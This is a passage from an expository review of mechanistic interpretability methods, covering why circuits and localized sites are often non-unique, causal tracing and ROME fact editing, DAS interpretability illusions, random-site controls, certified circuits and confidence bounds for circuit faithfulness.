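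Both methods found rows whose deletion made the models refuse, but the rows were mostly different. Of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both, compared with about 0.5% for two random lists. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, deleting the rows from either method, or from a combination of the two, raised the refusal rate to between 82% and 95% for requests involving hate or crime. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests.

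As a control, Eswar and colleagues deleted the same number of random rows from each layer. For crime, deleting the rows chosen by relevance propagation gave a refusal rate of 93%, compared with an average of 26% for three random sets. For hate, the rates were 81% and 27%. The choice of rows therefore matters a great deal, even though no single choice is correct. The researchers claim that their rows are sufficient and specific, but explicitly do not claim that they are necessary or unique. The edits also raised the refusal rate on a harder test, made of harmless requests that look harmful, from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

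Removing the rows in either list leads to refusal, but removing many other sets would too, so it would be wrong to call either list "the refusal neurons". The small overlap between the lists also does not prove that there are two separate mechanisms, because different rows may feed the same signal later in the network.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested that possibility for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The study varied how common the words were and repeated the search on fresh samples, which produced 75 circuits. A circuit found with one kind of word generally worked for the others, even though circuits for rare and common words had different edges. The different edges alone were therefore not good evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.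 In every model except the smallest, a core of edges that appeared for most word types recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

As a positive control, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that, in six of them, the rules relied on different components. The same analysis detected the difference in all six, so its failure to find one in the Pythia models is informative. The researchers advise running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In these models, that core is a more defensible site than any one of the 75 circuits.

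### When a random network matches the algorithm

Interchange interventions can expose a missing pathway, but they become uninformative if the researcher has too much freedom in reading the network's activations. So far, each intermediate value belonged to particular neurons. In a larger network, a value may be spread over a whole layer, so researchers look for a one-to-one function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that re-expresses the layer's activations $h$ as new coordinates. They swap the coordinate that is supposed to hold the value and convert the result back:

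$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\ \text{with one part taken from}\ \phi(h_s)\big).$$

Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, so the layer loses no information about the input, and that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

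Because each input leaves its own trace, a flexible enough map can recognize which inputs the network received. The map can then carry out the algorithm itself and choose activations from which the later layers happen to produce the required answer. The second assumption ensures that such activations exist, so the match is real even though the map does the computation.

The researchers then trained flexible maps on actual networks. For the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, Pythia models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, although they cannot do the task. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched, maps for random networks exceeded 80%. An earlier study had found that the first layer was the easiest to align with the algorithms it tested, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

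Sutter and colleagues agree that keeping the maps linear avoids the trivial result. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Their results offer a partial guide, because the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. A perfect score from a simple map is therefore better evidence than the same score from a complex one. Repeating the analysis on random copies of the network, as with probes, would show whether a given kind of map is too flexible.

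Philosophers met this problem before neural network researchers did. They once proposed that a physical system runs an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, but many came to think this condition was too easy to satisfy because of "triviality arguments". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that loose rules for mappings can lead researchers to claim too many representations. They argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction. An auditor could sensibly apply this by fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on inputs of a different kind.

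In another of their examples, even a simple, exact mapping is a poor guide to where a variable is stored. One system receives four inputs, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs whether the two checks agree. Another system stores only the first check and the final answer. These two values determine the missing check. For example, if the first pair is equal and the final answer is "disagree", the last pair must be unequal. A one-to-one mapping therefore turns the second system into the first, even though the second system has no separate variable for the check on the last pair.

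Two 2026 papers make the same point formally. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that several alignment maps can exist between the same network and algorithm.

### Reporting a set of sites

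*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends confidence sets, which suit these cases. After only the faithfulness test on the two pathways, a tool would be correct to report that either pathway suffices and that the data do not distinguish between them. After the added interventions, it would be correct to report that the model uses both. For the second XOR network, it would be correct to report one neuron for AND and two candidates for OR.

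Nobody can list every equivalent circuit in a language model, but a tool could run its search many times and report the parts that recur. If the other parts keep changing while the circuits work equally well, the tool could report "no unique site". Finding the same circuit every time would not prove that a site is unique, because the search could have a consistent bias, whereas finding different circuits that work equally well does prove that it is not. "No unique site" differs from "nothing found" because it means the tool found more than one site that works.

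Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If an engineer wants only to predict or control a model's behavior, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. The two-pathway example shows the limit of this view, because setting $A$ to 1 switches the output on, but switching it off requires dealing with $B$ as well. An auditor who has to certify that a model can no longer do something dangerous likewise has to account for every pathway that could produce the behavior.

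None of these studies measured how often tools report a single site in models built to be distributed. The enumeration of tiny networks comes closest, but it did not test attribution methods or probes. A direct measurement would require training networks to have a known number of equivalent pathways and counting how often attribution methods, probes and circuit discovery each report only one.

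## Edits that work as well where the tool did not point

Researchers often confirm a candidate site by editing the model there. If the behavior changes as expected, they count that as evidence for the site. This can mislead them if they never try the same edit elsewhere.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

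1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the program stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops answering "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect of that activation is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this came from MLP layers, which process each token separately.

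The team concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts, and tested this by rewriting them. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A key vector $k$ stands for the subject, and $Wk$ is what the layer returns about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the layer's activations for the name over 50 short contexts, which gives the key $k_*$. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about the subject. Finally, it changes the matrix:

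$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other input, the edit can only add a multiple of the single vector $v_* - Wk_*$, which is why it has rank one.

After these edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 100% of test cases, and in 96.4% when Meng and colleagues rephrased the prompt. They also repeated the edits at other layers and tokens. Edits generalized best in the middle layers, on the last token of the subject, which was also where they had measured the largest effects with tracing. They took this as confirmation of the tracing results, but they were comparing averages over many facts.

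### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, knew, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer, the score for an edit is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}} .$$

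If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at some layer should be easy to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

| Used to predict the edit's score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

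Tracing predicted edit success poorly partly because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. This cannot fully explain the result, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to predict, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

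Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different matter from where a change can override that information. Tracing could therefore be correct despite these results. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 cannot confirm that the model stores the fact there.

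### The best possible edit at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested a claim about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Following the earlier method of inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The method then steers the model by adding a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.

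For comparison, they steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. They scored the answers on truthfulness times informativeness, so that a model could not score well by giving noncommittal answers. Steering the chosen heads produced far higher scores than steering the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. Truthfulness therefore seemed to be localized in the chosen heads.

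However, the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the vector is probably noisy too, so steering may fail because the edit is poor rather than because the head is the wrong place to intervene. A fair comparison requires the best possible edit at every set of heads.

To find it, Wang and Veitch borrowed a training method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. For a question $x$ with a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, training minimizes

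$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^+|x)}{\pi(y^-|x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^-|x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. Training makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one, until the logarithm reaches a target of $1/(2\tau)$. To confine the edit to a set of heads $S$, they allowed it to change a layer's output $r$ only in this form:

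$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h .$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the rest of the network. The trained parameters are $b_h$, which acts as a steering vector for head $h$, and $a$, which sets how strongly the edit applies to each input.

Training through all the heads gave an almost ideal combination of truthfulness and informativeness. Restricting the edit to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well. Restricting it to 16 random heads often did too, even though the same random sets had done badly with fixed vectors. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result for all the heads, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

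The experiment covers one model and one behavior. The edits are also less local than they look, because $a$ applies to every head in the layer, so information from the other 31 heads can help determine when an edit that writes through one head takes effect. The chosen heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on the text the model generates.

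### How much a successful edit proves

The value of a successful edit as evidence depends on how often the same edit succeeds elsewhere:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{success at a true site})}{\Pr(\text{success at another site})} .$$

If an edit works as often at random sites as at true ones, its success at the named site is no evidence that the tool named the right site. In the single-head experiment, the edit worked at 5 of 24 random heads, or 21%. Even if an edit at a true site always succeeded, success would multiply the odds that the named site is a true one by only 1/0.21, or about 4.8. For a head picked blindly from 1,024, the odds would rise from 1:1,023 to about 1:213.

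The 16 heads the tool named may still matter, but the evidence for that has to come from something else, such as ablation. An auditor who monitors truthfulness by watching only those heads could miss changes in other heads that can alter the behavior just as well.

### A direction that the model does not normally use

Searching for the best edit can also create an effect at a place that plays no part in the behavior. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole layer. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction so that patching it changes the output as intended.

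Suppose that a layer has two activations. The first differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant: it would change the output, but it is 0 for every normal input. Let the output equal the second activation. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. Patching from A into B along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v .$$

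| What the researcher copies from A | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch measures the difference in the first activation and adds part of it to the second. It controls the output through a state, (0, 1), that no normal input produces.

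Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small when the model was completing sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues compared this MLP with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

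| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on activations that later layers do not use. The search found an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, which is strong evidence that the search itself produced the effect.

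Rank-one fact editing can work in the same way. Such an edit measures a layer's activations along one direction and adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion, much as a patch along one direction does. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with changes along a single direction, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, every edit's score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, which would help explain what Hase and colleagues found. ROME still works as an editor, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact.

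### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the test that removes the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues had described a tiny network whose three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of its direction that the output ignores, only 20% of the effect remained, so the test would reject the correct answer. This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its new length. Calculated the same way, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect. If both directions are scaled back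 to length 1, both keep 100%. The test therefore fails to single out the illusory direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP patch made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing half of the model's preference for the correct name matters when several components contribute to it. Wu and colleagues add that the fact experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the directions would probably not generalize.

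Wu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the MLP layers carry hardly any information about the names' positions. Neither team would therefore name the layer 8 MLP as the site, and this agreement is what matters most to an auditor.

### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a check that does not require settling this dispute. The check compares the effect of patching along a learned direction with the effect of copying all the activations at the same place, which involves no training. In the two-activation example, patching along the diagonal direction changes the output by 1, but copying everything changes it by 0. The two results differ because patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by −1. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a patch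 always add up to the effect of the whole patch.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared copying a trained direction with copying the whole activation in six small language models, at 18,221 combinations of a layer and a part of the sentence. Directions trained with the usual DAS objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them (90%). At 4,300, the direction moved the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

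A site may be genuine even if its effect is larger than that of the whole component containing it. For example, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. But the larger effect is not additional evidence for the site.

### Running the same edit at random sites

Wang and Veitch's experiment suggests repeating the search at random sites as a control. The researcher draws many random sets of components from the same layers, each the same size as the set the tool identified. They find the best edit for each set with the same data and training budget, then score all the edits on new prompts. If the random sets do as well as the identified set, within a margin chosen in advance, the researcher should report that editing did not localize the behavior.

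In 2026, researchers applied simpler versions of this control, with mixed results. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied a model that handles images and text. They used 12 versions of a method for finding attention heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, and selected 100 heads with each. They then forced the selected heads to attend to either the right or the wrong part, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than random heads from the same layers. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one random set could have made the selected heads look either special or useless.

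Blocking the heads' view of the image gave a clearer result. For two of the 12 sets, it reduced the probability of the right answer more than it did for any of 250 random sets. This gave Kadir and Sonntag evidence that the model needs those heads, which steering had not provided. *State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) also used ablation and reports that removing 12 selected heads did more damage than removing any of 60 matched random sets. But the loss was only 4 percentage points, and performance collapsed only when the researchers removed many more heads.

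Steering can pass a control too. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied wrong plus and minus signs in the mathematics of five language models, and traced the sign to layers near the end of all five. Subtracting one direction from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B corrected 13 of 14 new errors in which the model had written a minus, while random directions and edits at control layers had no effect. The same method corrected almost none of Phi-4's errors, apparently because about 15 of its layers write the sign redundantly. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a site is not involved, especially if the researcher has tried only one kind of edit.

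It also helps to test the choice of site separately from the choice of direction. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning, includes one control with random heads and the intended direction, and another with the selected heads and a random direction. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering Gemma 2 9B at selected activations gave an average accuracy of 83.96%, compared with 79.08% at random ones. The choice of site can explain the 4.9-point difference, but not any improvement that random sites also produce.

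Even a compact edit can act through a distributed mechanism. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes two tasks in which changing one or two directions redirected the model's next step. In one task, removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of the effect, and matched controls left it intact. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

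A fair comparison with random sites also requires searching for the best edit at each one. Kadir and Sonntag instead applied the same fixed change to attention everywhere. A named site's advantage over random sites under a fixed edit may disappear once each site gets its own best edit, as it did for the truthfulness heads.

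## A circuit finder that can abstain

A random-site control can cast doubt on a site only after a tool has identified it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes abstaining part of the search itself. The procedure runs an ordinary circuit finder many times on different parts of the same dataset. It keeps only the components that the finder picks nearly every time, rules out those it almost never picks, and abstains on the rest.

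### Voting on each component

The researcher supplies a circuit finder and a set of examples that share a concept or task, such as 50 photographs of digital watches. The procedure has four steps:

1. Delete each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, independently of the others.
2. Run the finder on the remaining examples and record which components it includes.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the paper) and calculate $p_u$, the share of runs that included component $u$.
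4. Compare the shares with a threshold $\tau$ of at least 0.5:

$$\text{decision for } u = \begin{cases} \text{in} & \text{if } p_u > \tau,\\ \text{out} & \text{if } 1 - p_u > \tau,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The certified circuit contains only the "in" components. The guarantee is that no set of up to $r$ edits to the dataset can reverse the majority vote on a component marked "in" or "out". An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

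$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor .$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the fraction is log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so $r = 4$. Three components might then come out as follows:

| Runs that include the component | Runs that leave it out | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | In |
| 55% | 45% | Abstain |
| 4% | 96% | Out |

To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone changes $r$ examples. The deletion step removes all of them in a fraction $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the runs, so the finder gets the same data as before. Only the other runs can turn out differently, so a component's share can fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and four changes, the largest possible fall is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, so a component that started above 0.9 stays above 0.556 and keeps its majority. With five changes, the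 lower limit would be 0.49, and the component could lose its majority.

The same arithmetic shows a gap in the guarantee. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but their proof covers only the majority vote. After four changes, a component's share of the vote could fall from 95% to about 61%. It would keep its majority, but a new run would abstain on it. A component just below the threshold could also rise above it and join the circuit.

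A finite number of runs only estimates $p_u$, so the procedure tests each decision statistically and corrects for the number of components. At $\tau = 0.9$, a component chosen in 950 of 1,000 runs passes, but one chosen in 95 of 100 does not, because a component with a true share of exactly 0.9 has about a 6% chance of being chosen at least that often. An abstention can therefore mean that the researcher needs more runs.

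### Smaller circuits, with uneven gains in accuracy

Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 100 classes. They chose $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives a radius of only 1. For GPT-2 small, they used EAP-IG as the finder, with 100 prompts per task. They then ran each circuit without the rest of the model and measured how often it gave the correct answer. The table shows accuracy at each circuit's best size, with size as a percentage of all candidate components.

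| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Ordinary size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, unusual poses and settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2, harder indirect object, distracting text | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
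| GPT-2, greater-than, distracting text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 56% higher accuracy", is the relative increase from 60% to 94% in the second row. The ResNet results in the table come from the most successful of three methods for scoring components. Across all three scoring methods and five sets of photographs, the median relative gain in accuracy was 8%, and the median reduction in size was 29%. With the other two methods, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by only one or two percentage points. On ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, the best certified and ordinary circuits differed in accuracy by at most about 2 points. In GPT-2, the main benefit was smaller circuits, with reductions of 2% to 80%. The researchers tried nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ on GPT-2 and reported the best one for each task, which favors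 the certified circuits somewhat.

High accuracy on these image tests does not mean that a circuit explains the model. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits are right 94% of the time, so the circuits behave very differently from the model. The researchers tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100% on pictures of digital watches. An auditor who wants to know why the model gets the other 93% wrong would learn little from this score.

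The threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging many runs achieves. For comparison, Anani and colleagues used the same 1,000 runs but kept every component chosen in more than half of them. These circuits were more accurate than ordinary ones but clearly less accurate than the certified ones.

Together, these runs take only about 2.4 times as much computation as one run, because the program scores each photograph once and reuses the scores. A finder such as ACDC could not reuse scores so easily, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

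A larger radius requires more data. With 50 photographs per class, raising the radius well above 3 pushed abstention toward 50% to 75% and sharply reduced accuracy. With 500 photographs per class, abstention stayed below 30% up to a radius of 11. For GPT-2, the researchers certified a radius of 59 by deleting each of the 100 prompts with probability 0.99. That leaves one prompt per run on average, and none in about 37% of runs, so the certificate depends partly on how the program handles an empty dataset.

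### What the abstentions contain

For digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons the procedure abstained on responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call such neurons spurious, and removing them raised accuracy. But the model may well use wrists to recognize watches, and an auditor looking for shortcuts would want to know if it does.

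Suppose half of a hospital's films have a tag and the model relies on it. The finder might include the component that responds to the tag only in runs that keep enough tagged films, so the procedure would abstain on that component. If every film had a tag, the procedure could certify the same component. An auditor should therefore read the list of abstentions as well as the circuit.

Unstable components can also be useful substitutes for one another, like the edges that varied between circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A finder can reasonably abstain on such edges if it could equally have selected others, but abstaining does not mean the edges are irrelevant.

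### Stable mistakes

The certificate describes how one finder responds to changes in the examples, not whether the finder is right. Anani and colleagues did not test models with known circuits or deliberately distributed computations, so the predictions below follow from the voting rule, not from their results.

If the finder keeps 72 of the 144 equal heads, in effect at random, each head appears in about half of the runs, so the procedure abstains on all of them and returns an empty circuit. That is the right report, since no head stands out. If the finder keeps only five heads, each one is missing from about 97% of runs, so at $\tau = 0.9$ the procedure marks every head "out". The circuit is still empty, but an auditor could easily misread those marks as proof that none of the heads contributes.

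In practice the choice is not fully random, because every run uses part of the same dataset. A head that scores well by luck on the whole dataset will tend to score well on parts of it too. If the errors are normally distributed and the finder keeps half of the heads, a head that scores $z$ standard errors above average on the full dataset appears in a share of runs of about

$$\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{1-p_{\text{del}}}{p_{\text{del}}}}\right),$$

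where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The luckiest of 144 heads has a $z$ of about 2.63. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ it appears in 81% of runs, and the procedure abstains. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the rate in the image experiments, it appears in 98%, and the procedure certifies it even at $\tau = 0.95$. The certificate would be valid, because changing one example would not reverse the vote. But a new dataset would probably have a different luckiest head.

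A constant bias is worse because new data do not expose it. If attribution patching overrates the same useless component on every prompt, the finder will choose it in every run, and the procedure will certify it at any threshold. Similarly, when two pathways are interchangeable, a finder that always tests them in the same order will always keep the same one, and the certified circuit will omit the other.

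### Variation between datasets and between methods

Méloux and colleagues measured the variation in discovered circuits instead of filtering it out. Their average overlap of 0.56 came from bootstrap samples, which draw as many prompts as the original dataset contains but allow repeats. Such a sample omits about 37% of the original prompts, so a certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover it. The overlap rose to 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, which they did for only two of the three tasks.

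Changing the method mattered more. For the greater-than task in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one of the seven versions of the method produced a circuit that shared only 3 of 35 edges with the most typical circuit. For the indirect object task, the lowest overlap was 1 edge in 14. These circuits were very small, and those for the indirect object task disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, so their low overlap is partly due to circuits that did not work.

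Certification would not remove this kind of variation, because it keeps the finder and its settings fixed. Two researchers using different finders could certify circuits for the same behavior that share almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Certification addresses only instability caused by the choice of examples.

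Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used a simpler filter. They scored edges on ten bootstrap samples and found that 9.1% of the edges for the indirect object task in GPT-2 had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Their filter keeps an edge only if a confidence interval for its score lies entirely on one side of a cutoff:

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}},$$

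where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. This interval is too narrow as a measure of uncertainty about new data. The spread between bootstrap samples already estimates that uncertainty, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too short. Used alone, the filter improved how closely circuits matched Gemma-2 on the indirect object task, but on GPT-2 it more than doubled the error. Nikankin and colleagues judged the filter by faithfulness, not by comparison with known circuits.

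### Confidence bounds that survive repeated checking

Asiaee puts a confidence bound on the score of a circuit that somebody has already proposed. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the analyst fixes the number of test runs in advance. Analysts who keep checking and stop when the result looks good give chance many opportunities to mislead them. Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_n$ that are valid for every number of runs $n$ at once:

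$$\Pr(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\theta$ is the true average score. The simplest version divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. The half-width after $n$ runs is

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and the $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$. After 2,000 runs with $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval with a fixed number of runs. This is why the three heads that recover 0.964 of the name-completion behavior narrowly missed the target of 0.90: their lower bound was 0.894.

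In the sharper version, an imaginary gambler makes a series of bets that each candidate value of the average is wrong. If a value is right, the bets against it are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The procedure discards a value if the money does grow twentyfold. Because the scores varied little from prompt to prompt, the interval's half-width after 2,000 runs was only about 0.005.

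The analyst can also sample more heavily from inputs where failures seem likely. The bounds stay valid as long as the calculation gives those inputs less weight, but this approach does not necessarily save time. In one test on a digit-recognition network, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took a median of 3,800 runs when the program focused on earlier failures, and 1,217 when it sampled at random.

The permission to keep searching applies to one claim at a time, so an analyst who scans many circuits and reports the best one still has to correct for how many were scanned. The certificate also depends on how demanding the test is. In the digit network, Asiaee kept a random half of the units in one layer and tested the reduced network by swapping values between inputs. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, even this random selection received a certificate for 0.90 after 249 runs. None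 of the reduced networks did at a 50% chance.

### Calibration against known mechanisms

Asiaee checked the bounds in 500 simulated evaluations per setting, and they contained the true average score at least as often as claimed. Asiaee acknowledges that this does not show that the score captures the mechanism.

Geng and colleagues show that faithfulness can favor the circuit that behaves worse. In ten InterpBench models, they compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, faithfulness favored the worse circuit in 0% to 9% of comparisons, depending on the model. When the replacement signals were zeros, it did so in 72% of comparisons for one model, with an average loss of 61 percentage points. A tighter confidence bound on faithfulness would only make such a mistake look more certain.

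Other studies either test against known circuits or state a confidence level, but not both. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each component's activation from earlier components, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. On 16 small models with known circuits, their method was about as accurate as EAP-IG. But it gives no confidence level for an edge, so there is nothing to calibrate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* states an error rate of at most 10% false discoveries, but does not check that rate on a model with known features. Its test also measures whether features are related to the labels, not whether the model uses them.

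None of these studies shows that a method's confidence is calibrated against known mechanisms. Researchers could test the voting procedure directly by running it on all 86 InterpBench models, grouping the components by their share of the votes, and counting how many in each group belong to the known circuit. If vote shares could be read as probabilities, which Anani and colleagues do not claim, about 95% of the components chosen in 95% of runs would belong to that circuit.

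## Searches that came back empty, and when to believe them

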